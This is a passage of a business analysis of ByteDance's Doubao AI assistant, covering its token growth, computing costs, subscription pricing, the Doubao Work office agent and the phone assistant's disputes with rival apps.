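Most of this growth can't have come from new users of the app. Tokens grew 3.6 times between December and June, while Doubao's monthly users grew by less than 60 percent. If tokens had grown only as fast as users, the June total would have been about 78 trillion. The rest must have come from heavier use of the app, longer tasks and business customers. By then, Volcano Engine was concentrating on programming, AI agents and other work for companies.

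TMTPost argues that an AI product's cost is almost proportional to its number of users. Judging by the token figures, this seems to understate the problem for Doubao, because computing per user can also rise as people give it longer tasks.

ByteDance doesn't publish Doubao's running costs. TMTPost mentions reports that the company's net profit fell by more than 70 percent in 2025 and that AI computing was one of the main reasons. The scale of investment is clearer from its competitors' accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan, up 75 percent from a year earlier, and Tencent's was 52.8 billion yuan, up 176 percent. Both companies said most of the increase went into AI infrastructure.

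Moonshot AI restricted Kimi in July after the app grew faster than the company's computing power. Kimi gained about 16 million monthly users that month, a 62 percent increase to 42 million, and from 19 July Moonshot turned away new paying subscribers. Doubao had more than twelve times as many users by the same tracker's count, most of them presumably using it for free.

### Charging some users

On 4 May ByteDance listed three subscription plans for Doubao in Apple's app store. The standard plan cost 68 yuan a month, the middle plan 200 yuan and the professional plan 500 yuan. The consultancy Sinolytics linked the move to rapidly rising computing costs.

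The prices make more sense for people who give Doubao long tasks than for people who ask it occasional questions. At version 2.0's list prices, someone who ran three 50,000-token tasks a day would use about 72 yuan of computing a month, slightly more than the price of the standard plan. Someone who asked ten short questions a day would use about 3 yuan of computing a month.

TMTPost sees the wide range of prices as a test to find heavy users willing to pay, while everyone else stays on the free service. It expects ByteDance to make more money from shopping on Douyin than from subscriptions, and says the company expects most of its commercial return in 2027 or later.

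News of the plans alarmed some users. Doubao's monthly users fell for the first time, by about 6.1 million, according to third-party data that TMTPost cites without naming the tracker. In an online poll of more than 90,000 people, 43 percent said they would stop using the app if it charged.

The poll is weak evidence of what people would do, since its respondents were not a representative sample and the basic service remained free. The reported loss was also small, at less than 2 percent of Doubao's users by QuestMobile's count, and QuestMobile found 23 million more users in May than in March. The gain of 13.78 million in June was more than twice the reported loss. TMTPost suggests that most of those who left had hardly used Doubao.

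It is unclear whether enough people will pay for Doubao. If 1 percent of its June users took the standard plan, ByteDance would receive about 3.1 billion yuan a year. That is substantial for an app, but less than 5 percent of what Alibaba invested in a single quarter. To fund investment on that scale, ByteDance would need far more subscribers, or many more people on the higher-priced plans.

### Doubao Work

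ByteDance's other attempt to earn money from the Doubao name is Doubao Work, an agent for offices that it launched on 25 August. Users give it a goal, such as a finished report, rather than a series of questions. By 18 November it had more than 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers, according to company figures in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026).

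Annual recurring revenue is what current contracts would bring in over a year if every customer stayed, so ByteDance had not yet received 2 billion yuan. It would need about 2.5 million people on the 68-yuan plan to earn the same amount from the consumer app. Doubao Work had reached 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue in three months, which suggests that ByteDance may find it easier to charge companies than individuals.

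On 12 November ByteDance added models from other companies, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, although in early 2025 it had kept DeepSeek's model out of the Doubao app. 吕 (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*, notes that the product shows users how quickly each model will use up their allowance. Companies choosing office software are likely to want a choice of models, and ByteDance can charge them whichever one they pick.

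The 8 million daily users can't be added to those of the Doubao app, because ByteDance has not said how many people use both. No outside tracker has confirmed the 8 million figure. Even if it is accurate, it is small compared with the roughly 116 million people who probably opened the Doubao app on an average day in March.

### An assistant that operates other apps

ByteDance also wanted Doubao to carry out tasks in other companies' apps. The Doubao phone assistant is built into a phone's operating system and can read the screen and tap buttons. Someone looking for the cheapest bag of rice can ask it to open several shopping apps and compare prices.

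ByteDance introduced the Doubao phone assistant in December 2025 as a technical preview on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. Within days, some owners had trouble logging in to WeChat. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and then restricted what it could do in financial apps, some games and promotions that reward people for activity.

Other companies had practical reasons to object. Software that reads a screen and taps on it looks much like the tools fraudsters use to operate fake accounts. A bank or payment service can't easily tell whether the account holder approved each step, and it may be unclear who is responsible if the assistant sends money to the wrong person. Players could also use the assistant to cheat in competitive games.

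The companies probably had a commercial reason as well. If the phone assistant finds and orders a product, the customer may never see the adverts or recommendations that earn a shopping app money. Alibaba and Tencent also have their own assistants and would not want Doubao to come between them and their customers. Security may still have been a real concern. In February, WeChat had blocked links even to Tencent's own Yuanbao after users complained.

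The second Doubao phone went on sale in September 2026, and the problem continued. On 27 September Yicai reported on complaints that Honor of Kings, a Tencent game, was logging players out on the Nubia NaviX Ultra. The Doubao phone assistant's team advised players not to keep trying to log in on that phone for now.

Alibaba avoided much of this difficulty with Qwen by starting with services it owned. ByteDance can do the same with shopping on Douyin, but an assistant meant to work across the whole phone needs the cooperation of ByteDance's competitors. Even if the phones sell well, they may not increase Doubao's lead among AI-native apps, since QuestMobile counts assistants built into phones separately.

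### Do user totals still matter?

杜 and 罗 argue that user numbers are becoming a poorer guide to which AI company is ahead. Once an app has hundreds of millions of users, another occasional, free user adds little. They think the next stage of the competition will depend on which company handles more real tasks and earns income from them. Alibaba already uses token revenue as one of the main measures of its AI business.

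Xsignal makes a similar argument in its half-year study, which found that Anthropic's Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT but faster-growing revenue, because people used it for professional work. By this standard, Doubao's 528 million users in June look less impressive. ByteDance had to serve them all, while a smaller company could concentrate on customers who would pay for the computing they used.

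The argument for counting users is that a company needs people's attention before it can sell them anything. Xsignal agrees, and says a large audience secures an app's place as an entry point. ChatGPT had 1.264 billion monthly users by Xsignal's count, and individual subscriptions supplied 80.5 percent of its revenue. A large free audience can therefore become a paying one, although Chinese users have several good free assistants to choose from and may be less willing to pay.

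Doubao's heavy use strengthens this case. People opened Doubao more than twice a day on average, compared with fewer than 20 uses a month for Qwen, so ByteDance has many more chances than Alibaba to sell its users other services, such as a subscription, a product on Douyin or Doubao Work. So far, though, the evidence that ByteDance can get people to try these offerings is stronger than the evidence that it can cover the cost of serving those people.

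QuestMobile's autumn report falls between the two. It describes the "entry war" as nearly over, with companies now competing to get people to use their apps more often. According to the report, two kinds of product are winning: standalone assistants that can complete a task within their own services, and assistants built into a system that can carry a request through to delivery.

Competition from AI features inside other apps could be hard to see in the rankings. QuestMobile counted 1.16 billion monthly users of general-purpose assistants across different apps and devices in September, almost three times as many as Doubao had. TMTPost considers new AI features in WeChat and Alipay a possible threat to Doubao. If people start ordering food or booking doctors through WeChat's assistant, Doubao may lose some of its most valuable tasks while its monthly user total stays the same.
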